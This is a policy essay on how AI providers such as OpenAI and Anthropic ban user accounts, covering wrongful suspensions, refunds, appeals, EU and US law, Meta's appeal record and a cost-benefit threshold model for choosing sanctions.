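A banned user may also lose weeks of service she has paid for. Anthropic owes no refund if it ends a subscription over a breach of its terms. Anthropic's *Request a refund for a paid Claude plan* directs customers to a messenger inside their account, and those who can't log in have to write from another email address and copy in the old one. Only Apple can refund subscriptions bought through the iPhone app. If customers dispute the charge with their bank, Anthropic can't process a refund until the dispute is over. Customers in the European Economic Area and the UK may get a partial refund within 14 days of purchase.

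OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) make payments non-refundable except where the law requires otherwise. The company promises to refund unused prepaid services if it shuts down a product, but makes no such promise to users whose accounts it closes. People who run agents can lose a lot of money this way because they often buy credits in advance. A developer in *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning* had unused credits and an active subscription when OpenAI closed the account, and said the company had never cited a specific violation. A billing specialist was considering the refund.

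It would be fairer for a provider to keep payment only for the days or credits a banned user has consumed and refund the rest, whatever it thinks of the user. It could make an exception where the payment itself looks fraudulent.

Anthropic lets banned users export their data, with possible limits. Google may let people download data from some services, but not after certain violations, such as account hijacking or egregious content. OpenAI's export doesn't work for logged-out users, and the company doesn't say whether its separate privacy portal works for deactivated accounts, according to VPNLab's *ChatGPT is deactivating accounts without warning, even $200 Pro subscribers* (2026).

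How much of an agent survives a ban depends on where its harness runs. The shop owner runs hers on her own server, so she keeps the agent's instructions and its record of past refunds, and can connect them to another model. She would lose an agent built inside ChatGPT along with her account. Using a third-party harness therefore reduces what a user loses in a ban, although it may also make a ban more likely.

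### Mistakes that OpenAI has admitted

The clearest known case of wrongful suspensions was on 5 June 2026. OpenAI wrote on its status page that an "issue" had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly. It started investigating at 1:26 pm (UTC) and declared the affected services recovered at 4:09 pm, according to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). Three hours later it was still dealing with the effects on subscriptions and credits, as the timeline copied by Pingoru (2026) shows. OpenAI emailed the affected users but didn't say how many there were or explain the cause.

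The outage lasted nearly three hours, which is short compared with the usual wait for an appeal. OpenAI could act quickly because it had found one fault that explained many suspensions, and could restore the accounts together. When a mistake affects only one user, that user has to persuade a reviewer.

The quick repair may have missed some people. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support* (2026), a reply to a user who was still locked out suggested that OpenAI might have processed his appeal before it rolled out the general fix. (The reply dates the mass suspension to 5 July, apparently a slip.) If so, the reviewer repeated the original mistake by rejecting an appeal against a ban that the company was about to recognise as part of a mass error. After such an incident, a provider should reopen every appeal it rejected while the fault was active.

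Three weeks later OpenAI made another mistake, wrongly cancelling a small number of users' subscriptions. OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) records an incident that lasted about ten hours, starting on the afternoon of 25 June. A wrongful cancellation may stop an agent that depends on the subscription, even though the user hasn't been accused of anything.

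Appeal statistics can also miss mass errors. If a provider restores 50,000 wrongly banned accounts at once, it may count none of them as successful appeals, and its overturn rate may not change. Anthropic doesn't say how it counts such cases. A complete report would include every ban the provider reversed, whether or not the user appealed.

### Complaints that OpenAI hasn't confirmed

Users' public complaints about bans are weaker evidence. Scammers who were rightly banned can also claim to be innocent, and people who lost a $200 subscription are more likely to complain publicly than people who lost a free account. But these posts often include the provider's messages, or at least how long it took to reply, so they can show how an appeal went even when outsiders can't judge whether the ban was right.

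One long-time subscriber described such an appeal in *Account Deactivated* (2026). When OpenAI closed the account on 9 July, the user lost more than 30 custom versions of ChatGPT and 15 agents that they relied on for work. The user appealed the same day and reported that OpenAI called the deactivation an error and said it would restore access, but never did. Two days later, OpenAI wrote that it was upholding its decision to issue a "warning" and would consider no more appeals.

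These answers can't all be correct, even if the user had done something seriously wrong, because a warning leaves an account open and this one was closed. The post also shows a weakness in counting reversals, because OpenAI could have recorded this case as a successful appeal, a failed appeal or both. A useful count would include only accounts that users regained access to.

Complaints became more frequent on 7 November. VPNLab, a website about VPNs, collected reports from ChatGPT users who had lost their accounts without warning, several of them on the $200 plan. One reportedly belonged to OpenAI's access programme for security specialists and logged in with a physical security key. This user suspected that connecting through VPN servers in different regions had triggered the ban. If so, OpenAI banned the account over a suspicious network address despite the programme's identity check and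 the security key, which are much better evidence of who was using the account.

Another subscriber wrote that OpenAI had closed their account over a supposed link to a banned one, but that they had no other accounts. OpenAI rejected the appeal after about an hour. A customer of four years had a first appeal rejected within minutes and a second, detailed appeal rejected after about a minute. Support answered further messages only by telling the customer to use the appeal process, which was already closed.

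No person can read a detailed appeal, check the logs and reach a decision in one minute. OpenAI may have automated appeal reviews since its report for 2024, or a human may have decided the case earlier and blocked further appeals. A strong model might read the evidence more carefully than a tired employee with hundreds of cases, but it should be able to ask the user questions, and it shouldn't be the same model that flagged the account. Users also need to know whether a person has looked at their case.

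As of 8 November, OpenAI hadn't explained the bans, and nobody knew how many there were or whether they had a common cause. If one user's report is true, at least one ban in an earlier wave of complaints at the end of June was a mistake. The user said OpenAI apologized and restored the account after a week, but had reset the paid plan to the free one.

In *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, a developer suspects that an agent's instructions caused a mistaken ban. The developer had connected a moderation bot for the chat service Discord to a ChatGPT login. The bot's instructions listed sexual content involving children as material to delete, and OpenAI's filter may have mistaken this list for a request for such content. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, and a stolen key or a Discord user's message could also have triggered the ban.

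The guess is plausible because a moderation bot has to send the model whatever it is supposed to delete, and its harness repeats the instructions with every request. A reviewer who read the instructions in full would understand the bot's purpose in seconds. But because the accusation is serious, a provider will want to ban first and review later, which is defensible if the review follows within hours. The developer had appealed but had not received a reply by the time of the post.

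### When a whole organisation loses access

In April 2026, the same month that another company lost more than 60 Claude accounts, Anthropic banned an agricultural technology firm, according to alpinisme's *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*. About 70 employees woke up on a Monday to emails saying that Anthropic had suspended their accounts. Each email linked to a form for a personal appeal, so alpinisme first searched their own recent activity for a reason. Colleagues realised that Anthropic had banned the whole organisation only when they compared notes on Slack. Anthropic hadn't warned the firm's administrators either.

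The employees didn't know the reason for the ban, but wondered whether it was their conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites. Fertiliser is a plausible cause because some types can be used to make explosives, but an agricultural company can hardly avoid discussing it. A day and a half later, they were still waiting for an answer. alpinisme didn't report how the case ended, and Anthropic hasn't confirmed that the ban was a mistake.

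The firm also had a separate API account with the same administrators. Its keys kept working, and Anthropic sent a renewal bill after the suspension. But the administrators could no longer see the account's usage or costs, because Anthropic had banned their email addresses. It made little sense to leave the API open if Anthropic considered the firm dangerous enough to lock out 70 people without notice.

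This half-closed state is especially bad when a firm runs agents. Any agents on the firm's API account could continue to act and spend money while the people responsible for them could no longer see the account. The firm could still have removed the keys from its own software, but it couldn't have checked whether a thief was using a copy of them. Before suspending an organisation, a provider should pause its agents or make sure at least one administrator can still monitor them.

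Banning one member and asking the administrators about the flagged work would usually be a better first step than suspending the whole organisation. The administrators know who the person is and can check what the work was for. An attacker who controls the whole organisation could abuse this process, so the provider would still need a way to suspend everyone at once. But that kind of attack is unlikely at an established firm with dozens of ordinary users, so the provider can reasonably call the administrators first.

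Organisation-wide bans also distort appeal figures. If 70 employees appeal and Anthropic restores their firm's access, Anthropic could count that as 70 reversals or one. A few hundred such cases would noticeably raise the overturn rate, although each might come from a single wrong flag. Reports should therefore count organisations and individual users separately.

### What providers disclose

Anthropic's figures are incomplete, but the company does publish them, which lets others criticise them. Google's help pages on AI restrictions explain how to appeal but don't give the number of appeals or reversals. OpenAI's EU report for 2024 covers only users in member states. Anthropic's separate *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) is also narrow, covering only some features of Claude.ai between May and December 2025. It notes that the official template doesn't always suit a service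 like Claude.ai.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each measuring whether a company has disclosed a particular kind of information about its main model. One indicator covers how the company enforces its usage policy, and another covers how often it does so.

The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, though Wan and colleagues had changed many of the indicators in between. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. Anthropic disclosed enough to score on every indicator that OpenAI did except two, which covered rewards for finding flaws and the deletion of data. OpenAI therefore scored on no enforcement indicator that Anthropic missed.

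The index measures openness, which is only a precondition for judging fairness. A company could publish the exact number of its bans and still ban the wrong people. None of the 100 indicators specifically covers appeals or mistaken bans, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how likely the provider is to correct an error. Adding the overturn rate alone would be risky, since companies can lower it by rejecting appeals. An indicator based on the results of a random audit would be harder to manipulate.

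Wan and colleagues suspect that the big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Companies probably have even less reason to publish their error rates. The first company to announce that 3% of its bans are wrong would make headlines, while a competitor with a rate of 10% could look better by staying silent.

Providers might also object that such figures would help abusers. This concern justifies withholding each classifier's error rate and the threshold at which it flags an account, but not a half-yearly error rate for broad categories such as fraud or regional rules. Knowing that 2% of fraud bans are wrong, for example, doesn't help a fraudster avoid being banned.

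## What the law requires and what social media appeals show

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires many online services to publish how often users complain about restrictions, how often the services reverse those restrictions, and how accurate their automated tools are (Council of the EU, 2022). The Act also gives users most of the elements of due process. But lawmakers wrote it with social networks and marketplaces in mind, and the most useful parts may not apply to someone banned from an AI service.

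### Five duties and the services they bind

The Act sorts services into nested categories. An intermediary service transmits or stores information from its users. A hosting service, such as a file backup site, is an intermediary that stores this information at the user's request. An online platform, such as a social network, is a hosting service that also spreads the information to the public at the user's request.

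| Article | What the user gets | Services it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Clear terms that explain the restrictions, the use of automated decisions and human review, and the complaints procedure | All intermediary services |
| 17 | A statement of reasons, at the latest when the restriction starts | Hosting services, including online platforms |
| 20 | A free complaint, open for at least six months, that automation alone can't decide | Online platforms, except small companies |
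| 21 | Review by an independent outside body | Online platforms, except small companies |
| 23 | A warning before suspension for frequently posting manifestly illegal content | Online platforms, except small companies |

Article 14 also requires a service to enforce its terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights. This is the vaguest of the five duties and the only one that applies to every intermediary.

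Article 17 is much more specific, requiring the service to state the facts it relied on, the law or contract term it applied and why, any use of automation, and how to challenge the decision. The email a ChatGPT user received in December 2025, which mentioned only activity "not permitted under our policies", would fall well short of this. Services don't have to give spammers reasons for removing deceptive high-volume commercial content.

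Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, though software can sort complaints and suggest answers. A platform that rejected a detailed appeal after about a minute, as OpenAI reportedly did in November, would struggle to show that anyone had supervised the decision.

A user can then go to any outside body that a national regulator has certified, or to court at any stage. The body has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex disputes. It charges the user little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees if it loses. The body can't force the platform to comply, so a user who wins may still be locked out.

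Article 23 requires a platform to warn users before suspending them for frequently providing manifestly illegal content, but not before suspending them for breaching the platform's own rules. The platform must consider the number of violations, their share of everything the user provided, their gravity and, where possible, the user's intention. If AI providers did the same, an agent that sends 2,000 requests a day and sets off one false alarm would look much less suspicious. The article also requires platforms to stop processing complaints from people who frequently file "manifestly unfounded" ones, but only after a warning. OpenAI uses the same phrase when it tells users not to misuse its complaints process.

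Articles 17 and 20 also apply only when a service restricts someone because *information* the user provided is illegal or breaks the terms. A ban for running OpenClaw on a flat-rate plan is about how the user connected, and a ban for living in an unsupported country is about where the user is. A provider could argue that neither article covers such bans, even if its service were a social network.

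### Which parts of an AI assistant count

A chatbot's answers are written by the provider's own model, so unlike a Facebook post, they aren't information from a user. But an assistant usually also stores chats and uploaded files, which resembles hosting. It may let people publish pages they made with it, which resembles an online platform unless publishing is only a minor side feature. It may also search the web, and the Act defines search engines separately. An API that receives and returns text and temporarily keeps a copy for the provider's own purposes fits none of these categories well.

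Anthropic took this piecemeal approach in its February 2026 report under the Act. The overview doesn't list which features of Claude.ai it covers. Web search is evidently included, because Anthropic describes how it and its outside search supplier block web addresses with illegal content. Anthropic mentions the training that shapes Claude's answers only as background, describing it as a protection that also applies to features outside the Act.

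Bans are hard to divide up like this because a banned user loses every feature at once. Anthropic lists action against accounts among its measures for the features the Act covers, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) adds that the company's reports under the Act include complaint handling for those features. Neither page makes clear whether a European user banned over an ordinary private chat has a right to reasons. Anthropic could avoid the question by giving every banned user the statement that Article 17 describes, which would take little extra work once a reviewer has decided on a ban.

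The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox have until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties that come with designation, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026).

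A caption in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) calls ChatGPT the first AI chatbot to fall under the Act. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission and OpenAI had already treated it as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024. They also note that many conversations never involve a web search, which is why the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". It is still unclear whether the chat function will ever get its own designation.

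The new status changes little for a banned user. Articles 20 and 21 bind online platforms, and being designated a very large search engine doesn't make a service a platform. The designation therefore gives ChatGPT's users no right to file a complaint or take a dispute to an outside body, though they might have one if another feature, such as publishing custom chatbots, counts as a platform. OpenAI will have to publish a short summary of its terms that includes the available remedies, and its full terms in the official languages of every member state where it offers the service.

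The rules on data access could be more valuable. From January, approved researchers can request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, a category that includes harm to fundamental rights. A research group could ask for a random sample of bans, which it would need to estimate how many are wrong. It would first have to persuade the regulator that wrongful bans are a systemic risk, and OpenAI would probably object that its chat accounts aren't part of the search engine.

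The Act can also push providers towards stricter action. Article 18 requires a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety to inform the police promptly, even if the crime is only "likely to take place". This rule didn't apply to the Tumbler Ridge account, which was Canadian, but OpenAI's threshold at the time, "credible and imminent planning", was narrower than the European one. If stored chats count as hosting, a provider that bans a European user over violent plans may also have to report that user.

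### Rules for business users

Regulation 2019/1150, the Platform-to-Business Regulation, seems to fit the shop owner's case. A service must give a business reasons for restricting or suspending its access, and normally 30 days' notice before ending that access altogether. Larger services must also have an internal complaints system.

However, the regulation covers services that bring businesses and consumers together, such as online marketplaces. Letslaw's *Digital Omnibus Regulation* describes its subject as platforms that connect sellers, suppliers and partners with users. A model provider that sells a shop a tool for answering customers' emails doesn't find those customers for the shop. The regulation might protect a developer who sells an app through a store inside a chatbot, because that developer does reach consumers through the provider.

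The regulation is still in force, although the Commission has proposed repealing it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to Kennedys' *Repeals effected by the Digital Omnibus Regulation proposal*, the Commission presents its repeals as consolidation, with most of the rules moving into other laws. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, objects that the Digital Markets Act relies on this regulation for some of its definitions, so lawmakers would have to amend that act first.

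In April the presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, suggested amending the regulation instead. The compromise in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) would keep the articles on terms, ranking and differentiated treatment indefinitely. The articles on suspensions and complaints would end on 31 December 2032, as under the Commission's proposal, so businesses that have these rights now would keep them for another six years either way. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and now have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

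### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies regardless of what kind of service a provider runs. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

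Software probably makes most of Anthropic's bans, so this rule could matter a lot. But it is hard to say which bans affect users "significantly". A ban would hardly qualify if the user only loses recipe suggestions, but it might if they need the tool to earn a living. The closest precedent is a 2023 case in which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts by automated decision, because the human involvement was little more than symbolic. A reviewer who confirms hundreds of flags an hour without opening the conversations could face the same criticism.

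The GDPR also entitles people to a copy of their data and, after an automated decision of this kind, to meaningful information about the logic involved. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form the person can understand. Trade secrets can limit what the company discloses, but a regulator or court must weigh them against the person's rights. A banned user who got a one-line email can therefore try an access request, which the company must normally answer within a month.

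The Omnibus might weaken this protection a little. The presidency's April text keeps the prohibition and its exceptions, but clarifies that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. Providers would find it easier to justify automatic bans, but would still owe the user a human review afterwards.

### Two bans in Portugal

Suppose the shop owner lives in Porto and the provider wrongly bans her organisation because her agent's refund emails resemble phishing. It also wrongly bans her neighbour, a nurse who writes crime novels, over a private chat about poisoning a character.

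The shop owner loses more and has fewer rights. Her API account hardly fits any category in the Digital Services Act, and the business regulation doesn't cover a tool she buys. She may be able to use the GDPR rule on automated decisions if she trades under her own name, but not if the banned customer is her company, because the GDPR protects only people. Consumer law doesn't apply because she uses the account for business.

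Her remaining option is a claim under her contract. If the provider is Anthropic, the contract allows immediate suspension and requires informal talks and then arbitration, and the company accepts no liability for the losses she would be claiming. Moving the agent to another provider would almost certainly be a better use of her time.

The nurse could rely on several laws. Under the Digital Services Act, the provider owes him a statement of reasons if storing his chats makes it a hosting service. He probably has no right to an Article 20 complaint, because he published nothing. If he had published the poisoning chapter through the assistant and lost his account over it, he would have a much stronger claim to the complaint process and an outside review. The Act thus protects users more when strangers can read their text than when the same text stays in a private chat, even though a private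 draft is less likely to harm anyone.

As a consumer, the nurse is also protected by the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms. Its list of terms that may be unfair includes those that let a business end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, unless it has serious grounds, and those that let it end a contract at its own discretion and keep the money for services it hasn't yet supplied. If there was no breach, a court might well order Anthropic to refund the unused weeks, despite its no-refund clause. But the sum is small, and a hobby novelist will find it hard to show that an automated ban affected him significantly.

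These laws have helped at least one paying social media user. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled for Danny Mekić, an X subscriber whose account became harder to find after X's systems wrongly linked one of his posts to child sexual exploitation. The court found that X hadn't explained the restriction properly, and in a parallel case it treated the restriction as an automated decision under the GDPR. The mistake resembles the suspected one with the Discord moderation bot, whose instructions listed the material it was supposed to delete. But X is plainly an online platform, so Mekić didn't first have to prove that the Act covered it.

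### Claims under American contract law

In the United States, a banned user usually has to show that the provider broke a promise. This is difficult when the contract allows the provider to end access on belief or suspicion. Courts read a duty of good faith into contracts, and in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, a company with discretion must use it honestly. But that duty generally can't override a power the contract expressly grants.

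Users who sue over account bans tend to lose, as the writer Meghan Murphy did in *Murphy v. Twitter*, which a California appeals court decided in 2021. Twitter had banned her permanently, and its terms allowed it to suspend accounts at any time "for any or no reason". The court also relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from many claims over their decisions to publish or remove other people's content. It's less clear how far Section 230 protects an AI provider that bans someone over private prompts, since the user didn't ask the provider to publish them.

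Even a user who wins may not get much. If Anthropic's liability cap holds, a subscriber on the $200 plan could recover at most $1,200. Few lawyers would take a case that small on its own, and wrongful bans are hard to combine into a class action because each user did something different.

Complaints about usage limits suit a class action better, because every subscriber saw the same advertisement. In *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026), filed in June, Karl Kahn, a subscriber from Washington, D.C., challenges how Anthropic marketed its Max plans. He had moved from the Pro plan to "Max 5x" in January and "Max 20x" in April. He claims the plans deliver far less than the five and twenty times more usage their names imply, and he wants refunds for subscribers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max*. Anthropic declined to comment, and the allegations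 were unproven when the article was published.

Kahn wasn't banned, but his approach suggests that a banned user should look for a specific promise from the provider. A business customer could rely on the 30-day notice period if Anthropic terminated the contract without giving that notice. If the forum post is accurate, the ChatGPT subscriber who was told in July that the deactivation was an error and that OpenAI would restore access can rely on that written statement. A general complaint that the provider misjudged someone's conversations is much weaker.

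### Meta's bans of 2025 and 2026

Social networks have handled appeals for far longer than AI providers, but Meta's recent record shows that things can still go wrong at an experienced company. In the summer of 2025, users in several countries reported waves of disabled Facebook and Instagram accounts. Meta acknowledged a technical error that had affected some Facebook groups. By early July, more than 25,500 people had signed a petition about wrongful bans and the lack of human support, according to *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026), which draws on reports by several news organisations.

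Some users lost their accounts over alleged child sexual exploitation. Madison Archer, an Australian beautician, had built a business account on Instagram over nine years. In June 2025 she shared a video of herself and her daughter. Meta disabled the account and rejected the appeal she filed minutes later. The company restored the account and apologised only after the broadcaster ABC contacted it.

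Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost her Facebook and Instagram accounts on 24 September 2026. Meta closed her appeal within minutes and told her she couldn't file another. She then paid $14.99 for a subscription that she expected to include human support, but got another chatbot, which closed her ticket. Ault found suspicious login attempts and suspects that someone had tried to hack her account. Meta hasn't said which rule she broke, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the ban was a mistake.

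This kind of support would also raise a legal question for European users, because Article 12 of the Digital Services Act requires every intermediary service to offer a means of contact that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. This requirement covers more services than the right to complain does, so it may also help people banned from AI services.

Meta has reported its mistaken removals both as a share of all removals and as a share of all content. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in January 2025 that one or two out of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. More recently, Meta reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. The second figure can be small even when many removals are wrong. For example, if a network removes 0.5% of all posts and 15% of those removals are wrong, it wrongly removes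 0.075% of all posts.

Meta also reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States in early 2025 as in the previous quarter. But it had relaxed several of its rules in January, and a company that removes less will make fewer mistaken removals even if its judgement is no better. At the end of 2025 a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives, and a quarterly average would hide much of that increase.

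### How often appeals succeed

By early 2026, users of online platforms in the EU had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through internal complaints, and the platforms had reversed about 30% of them, according to the European Commission. Most of these decisions concerned single posts or advertisements, not whole accounts.

Users who appealed to an outside body did even better. In the first half of 2025, these bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest bodies, overturned more than three quarters of the decisions it ruled on in its first year. Many of those were default decisions, in which the user won because the platform hadn't supplied the content, so they don't show that the platform's original decision was wrong.

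As with appeals at AI companies, these success rates probably overstate the share of decisions that are wrong, and a second stage of review can widen the gap. The next table follows a million restrictions, of which 2% are wrong, through both stages. It assumes that 30% of wrongly restricted users complain but only 3% of the others. The platform corrects 70% of the mistakes it is shown. Of those whose complaints fail, 10% of the wrongly restricted users go to an outside body, compared with 0.5% of the others. (All of these rates are invented, and for simplicity neither stage ever reverses a correct decision.)

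| | Wrongly restricted | Rightly restricted | Share wrongly restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All restrictions | 20,000 | 980,000 | 2% |
| Complaints to the platform | 6,000 | 29,400 | 17% |
| Complaints the platform rejects | 1,800 | 29,400 | 6% |
| Disputes before the outside body | 180 | 147 | 55% |

The platform reverses 4,200 of 35,400 complaints, or 12%. The outside body, if it always decides correctly, reverses 55% of its cases. Both rates are far above the real error rate of 2%, and they differ greatly from each other even though they concern the same platform. The outside body's rate is high mostly because only a small, self-selected group of users appeals to it.

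Of the 20,000 wrongly restricted users, 4,380 get their access back, only 180 through the outside body. The other 15,620, or 78%, stay restricted. Improving the outside body would hardly change that. If the share of wrongly restricted users who complain rose from 30% to 60%, perhaps because the platform gave them proper reasons and a simple complaint form, the platform alone would restore access for 8,400.

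### What carries over to AI accounts

The 30% success rate for complaints on social media platforms isn't a suitable target for AI providers. A reviewer can often judge a single post in seconds, while a ban may rest on months of conversations or a link to another account. Anthropic lifts the ban in roughly one appeal in ten, but the mix of cases is too different for this lower rate to show that its reviewers are stricter than Meta's.

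Privacy makes outside review harder too. Archer could show a journalist the video, and anyone could watch it and form an opinion. A banned AI user would have to hand over private chats, which may include customers' data or medical details and which the user may no longer have. The provider would have to disclose why it flagged the account, perhaps including technical signals it wants to hide from abusers. An outside body for AI accounts would need secure access to the chats and the provider's reasons, and staff who can tell a penetration test from an attack.

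Deciding for the user by default would be risky in this setting. If a social network doesn't supply a disputed holiday photo, letting the user win does little harm and gives the network a reason to cooperate next time. But it would be reckless to restore access for someone suspected of developing a biological weapon just because the provider missed a deadline. For disputes about plan restrictions or country of residence, a default rule would work as well as it does for photos, because a mistaken reinstatement would do little harm.

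A banned AI user loses no audience and can often switch to another provider the same day, so getting the account back may matter less than getting their data, unused money and an answer quickly. The shop owner needs a decision within hours, while the refunds her agent handles are piling up. A body that takes 90 days to decide could at best help her recover her prepaid credits, long after she has moved the agent to another model.

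## Choosing a sanction in proportion to the risk

Providers rarely know for certain whether a flagged user is guilty, and waiting until they do would leave dangerous accounts open. But banning on any suspicion would cut off many innocent users. How sure a provider should be before acting depends on how much harm a wrongful ban would do and how much harm the account could do if it stayed open.

### How sure is sure enough?

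Let *p* be the probability that an account is abusive, given all the evidence. Let *H* be the harm its user would do if nobody intervened, *e* the net effect of a ban (the share of that harm it really prevents), and *C* the cost of the ban to an innocent user. On average, banning the account prevents harm worth *p* × *e* × *H* and causes wrongful losses of (1 − *p*) × *C*. The ban does more good than harm when

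*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *e* × *H*)

Suppose a user may be preparing an attack that would do $50,000 of damage. A ban would prevent half of it, and a wrongful ban would cost an innocent user $2,000 in lost work. The threshold is 2,000 ÷ (2,000 + 25,000), or about 7%. Another user may be posting fake product reviews that do $100 of harm, and a ban would prevent only a fifth of it because almost any model can write them. The threshold is then 2,000 ÷ (2,000 + 20), or 99%. (All the amounts in these examples are invented.)

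*p* depends on how rare abuse is as well as on the classifier's score, so the score can't be used as *p* on its own. In the earlier example, when one account in 10,000 was abusive, only 9% of the accounts the detector flagged were guilty. That is high enough to justify a ban in the grave case but far too low in the petty one.

The threshold also rises as switching gets easier. If better open-weight models cut the net effect in the grave case from 0.5 to 0.1, the provider would need to be 29% sure instead of 7%.

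OpenAI lists the severity of a violation and past violations among the factors it considers when choosing a sanction. Severity corresponds to *H*, and past violations raise *p*, but the list omits the loss to an innocent user. Providers have little financial reason to consider that loss. Anthropic's business contract, for example, excludes lost profits from any claim and caps most other liability at 12 months of fees. A provider that counted only $100 in lost fees as *C* would ban in the grave case once *p* reached 0.4%.

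### Checking first, or doing something milder

Doctors face a similar choice when they don't know whether a patient is ill. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of illness. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without further tests above the upper one, and test first in between.

A careful review is the provider's equivalent of a test. Suppose a review costs $10, confirms 95% of correct flags and clears 90% of mistaken ones. In the grave case, the provider should review any account with a *p* between 0.9% and 59%, and ban at once only above that range. But if 40% of the preventable harm would happen during the review, the upper threshold falls to 14%, so urgency can justify an immediate ban on much weaker evidence.

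A temporary suspension largely avoids this problem because it stops the account while staff review it. If they finish within a day and the wrongly suspended user loses $100 instead of $2,000, the threshold for suspending falls to 0.4% in the grave case. In the petty case the threshold is still 83%, so even a suspension is usually too much. A usage cap that costs an innocent user $5 and works as well as the ban would lower the petty-case threshold to 20%.

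Milder sanctions are often less effective, though. The evidence threshold depends on the ratio of *C* to *e*, so it falls only if the burden on wrongly restricted users shrinks by a larger factor than the sanction's effect. A measure that burdens these users half as much as a ban but prevents only a quarter as much harm needs stronger evidence than the ban does.

### What the calculation leaves out

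At a threshold of 7%, a provider accepts more than 12 wrongful bans for every correct one, and at 0.4% it accepts about 250 wrongful suspensions for every correct one. These trades may be good for society as a whole, but each of those 250 people has done nothing wrong and is harmed to protect others.

Many people would say that a provider owes users a fair procedure regardless of how the costs and benefits compare, because it is accusing them of something and they can't answer an accusation they haven't heard. A provider that weighed only costs and benefits could always conclude that explaining a decision to one more small customer isn't worth the staff time, and the customers left without an explanation would tend to be those with the least money at stake.

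*Right-to-Act* (2026) proposes a "non-compensatory" decision procedure that fits this view, in which a high risk score can't make up for a missing requirement. In one of its case studies, an online platform's software proposes disabling an account immediately because of repeated automated flags, a resemblance to known abuse and a high confidence score. If a requirement isn't met, the system must defer the decision, pass it to someone else or ask for more information.

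In *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), an interview study with people who work on content moderation, one participant warned that users will undermine even an effective process if they don't expect fair outcomes from it. Participants also thought that users can accept a rule they dislike if they believe the process behind it is fair. A banned customer who gets a proper answer may be less likely to open a second account under another name.

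An attack can be over in three hours, so providers sometimes have to sanction a user before giving an explanation and a review. They can reasonably use the calculation to decide whether to act and how severely. But every sanctioned user should get an explanation and a review whatever the result, because without these nobody would find out that the provider had estimated *p* badly.

### Mathews v. Eldridge

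To decide how thorough a procedure should be, American courts usually use a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The ruling binds governments, not companies, but a provider could use the same test.

Eldridge was a disabled worker who had received Social Security benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency concluded from medical reports that he had recovered. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before the payments stopped, and the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to two. It weighed three factors: what the person stands to lose; the risk of a mistake and how much further safeguards would reduce it; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

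Eldridge stood to lose less than the welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 case in which the Court required a hearing before officials cut off welfare. People on welfare might have nothing to live on while they waited. Disability benefits didn't depend on need, and anyone who won an appeal got full back pay. The Court also considered how long a wrongful loss would last, which was more than a year for people who went all the way to a hearing. A wrongly banned business isn't compensated for the customers it loses, so a fast review matters more to it.

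The Court thought a hearing would do little to reduce the risk of mistakes, because disability decisions mostly rest on written medical reports. Welfare decisions more often depended on whether a witness was telling the truth. A cybersecurity flag is closer to the welfare cases, since the logs record what an agent did but not whether its owner had permission. Hearing the user's side is therefore valuable, although a phone call or an email exchange would usually be enough.

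The parties also argued about error rates, as people could about AI bans. Officials had reversed 58.6% of one group of appealed decisions but only 3.3% of all decisions. The Court replied that bare statistics rarely measure the fairness of a process well.

On cost, the Court expected almost everyone to demand a hearing if payments continued until then. Abusers would likewise appeal if doing so automatically reopened their accounts, so a provider should be free to keep an account closed while it reviews the appeal.

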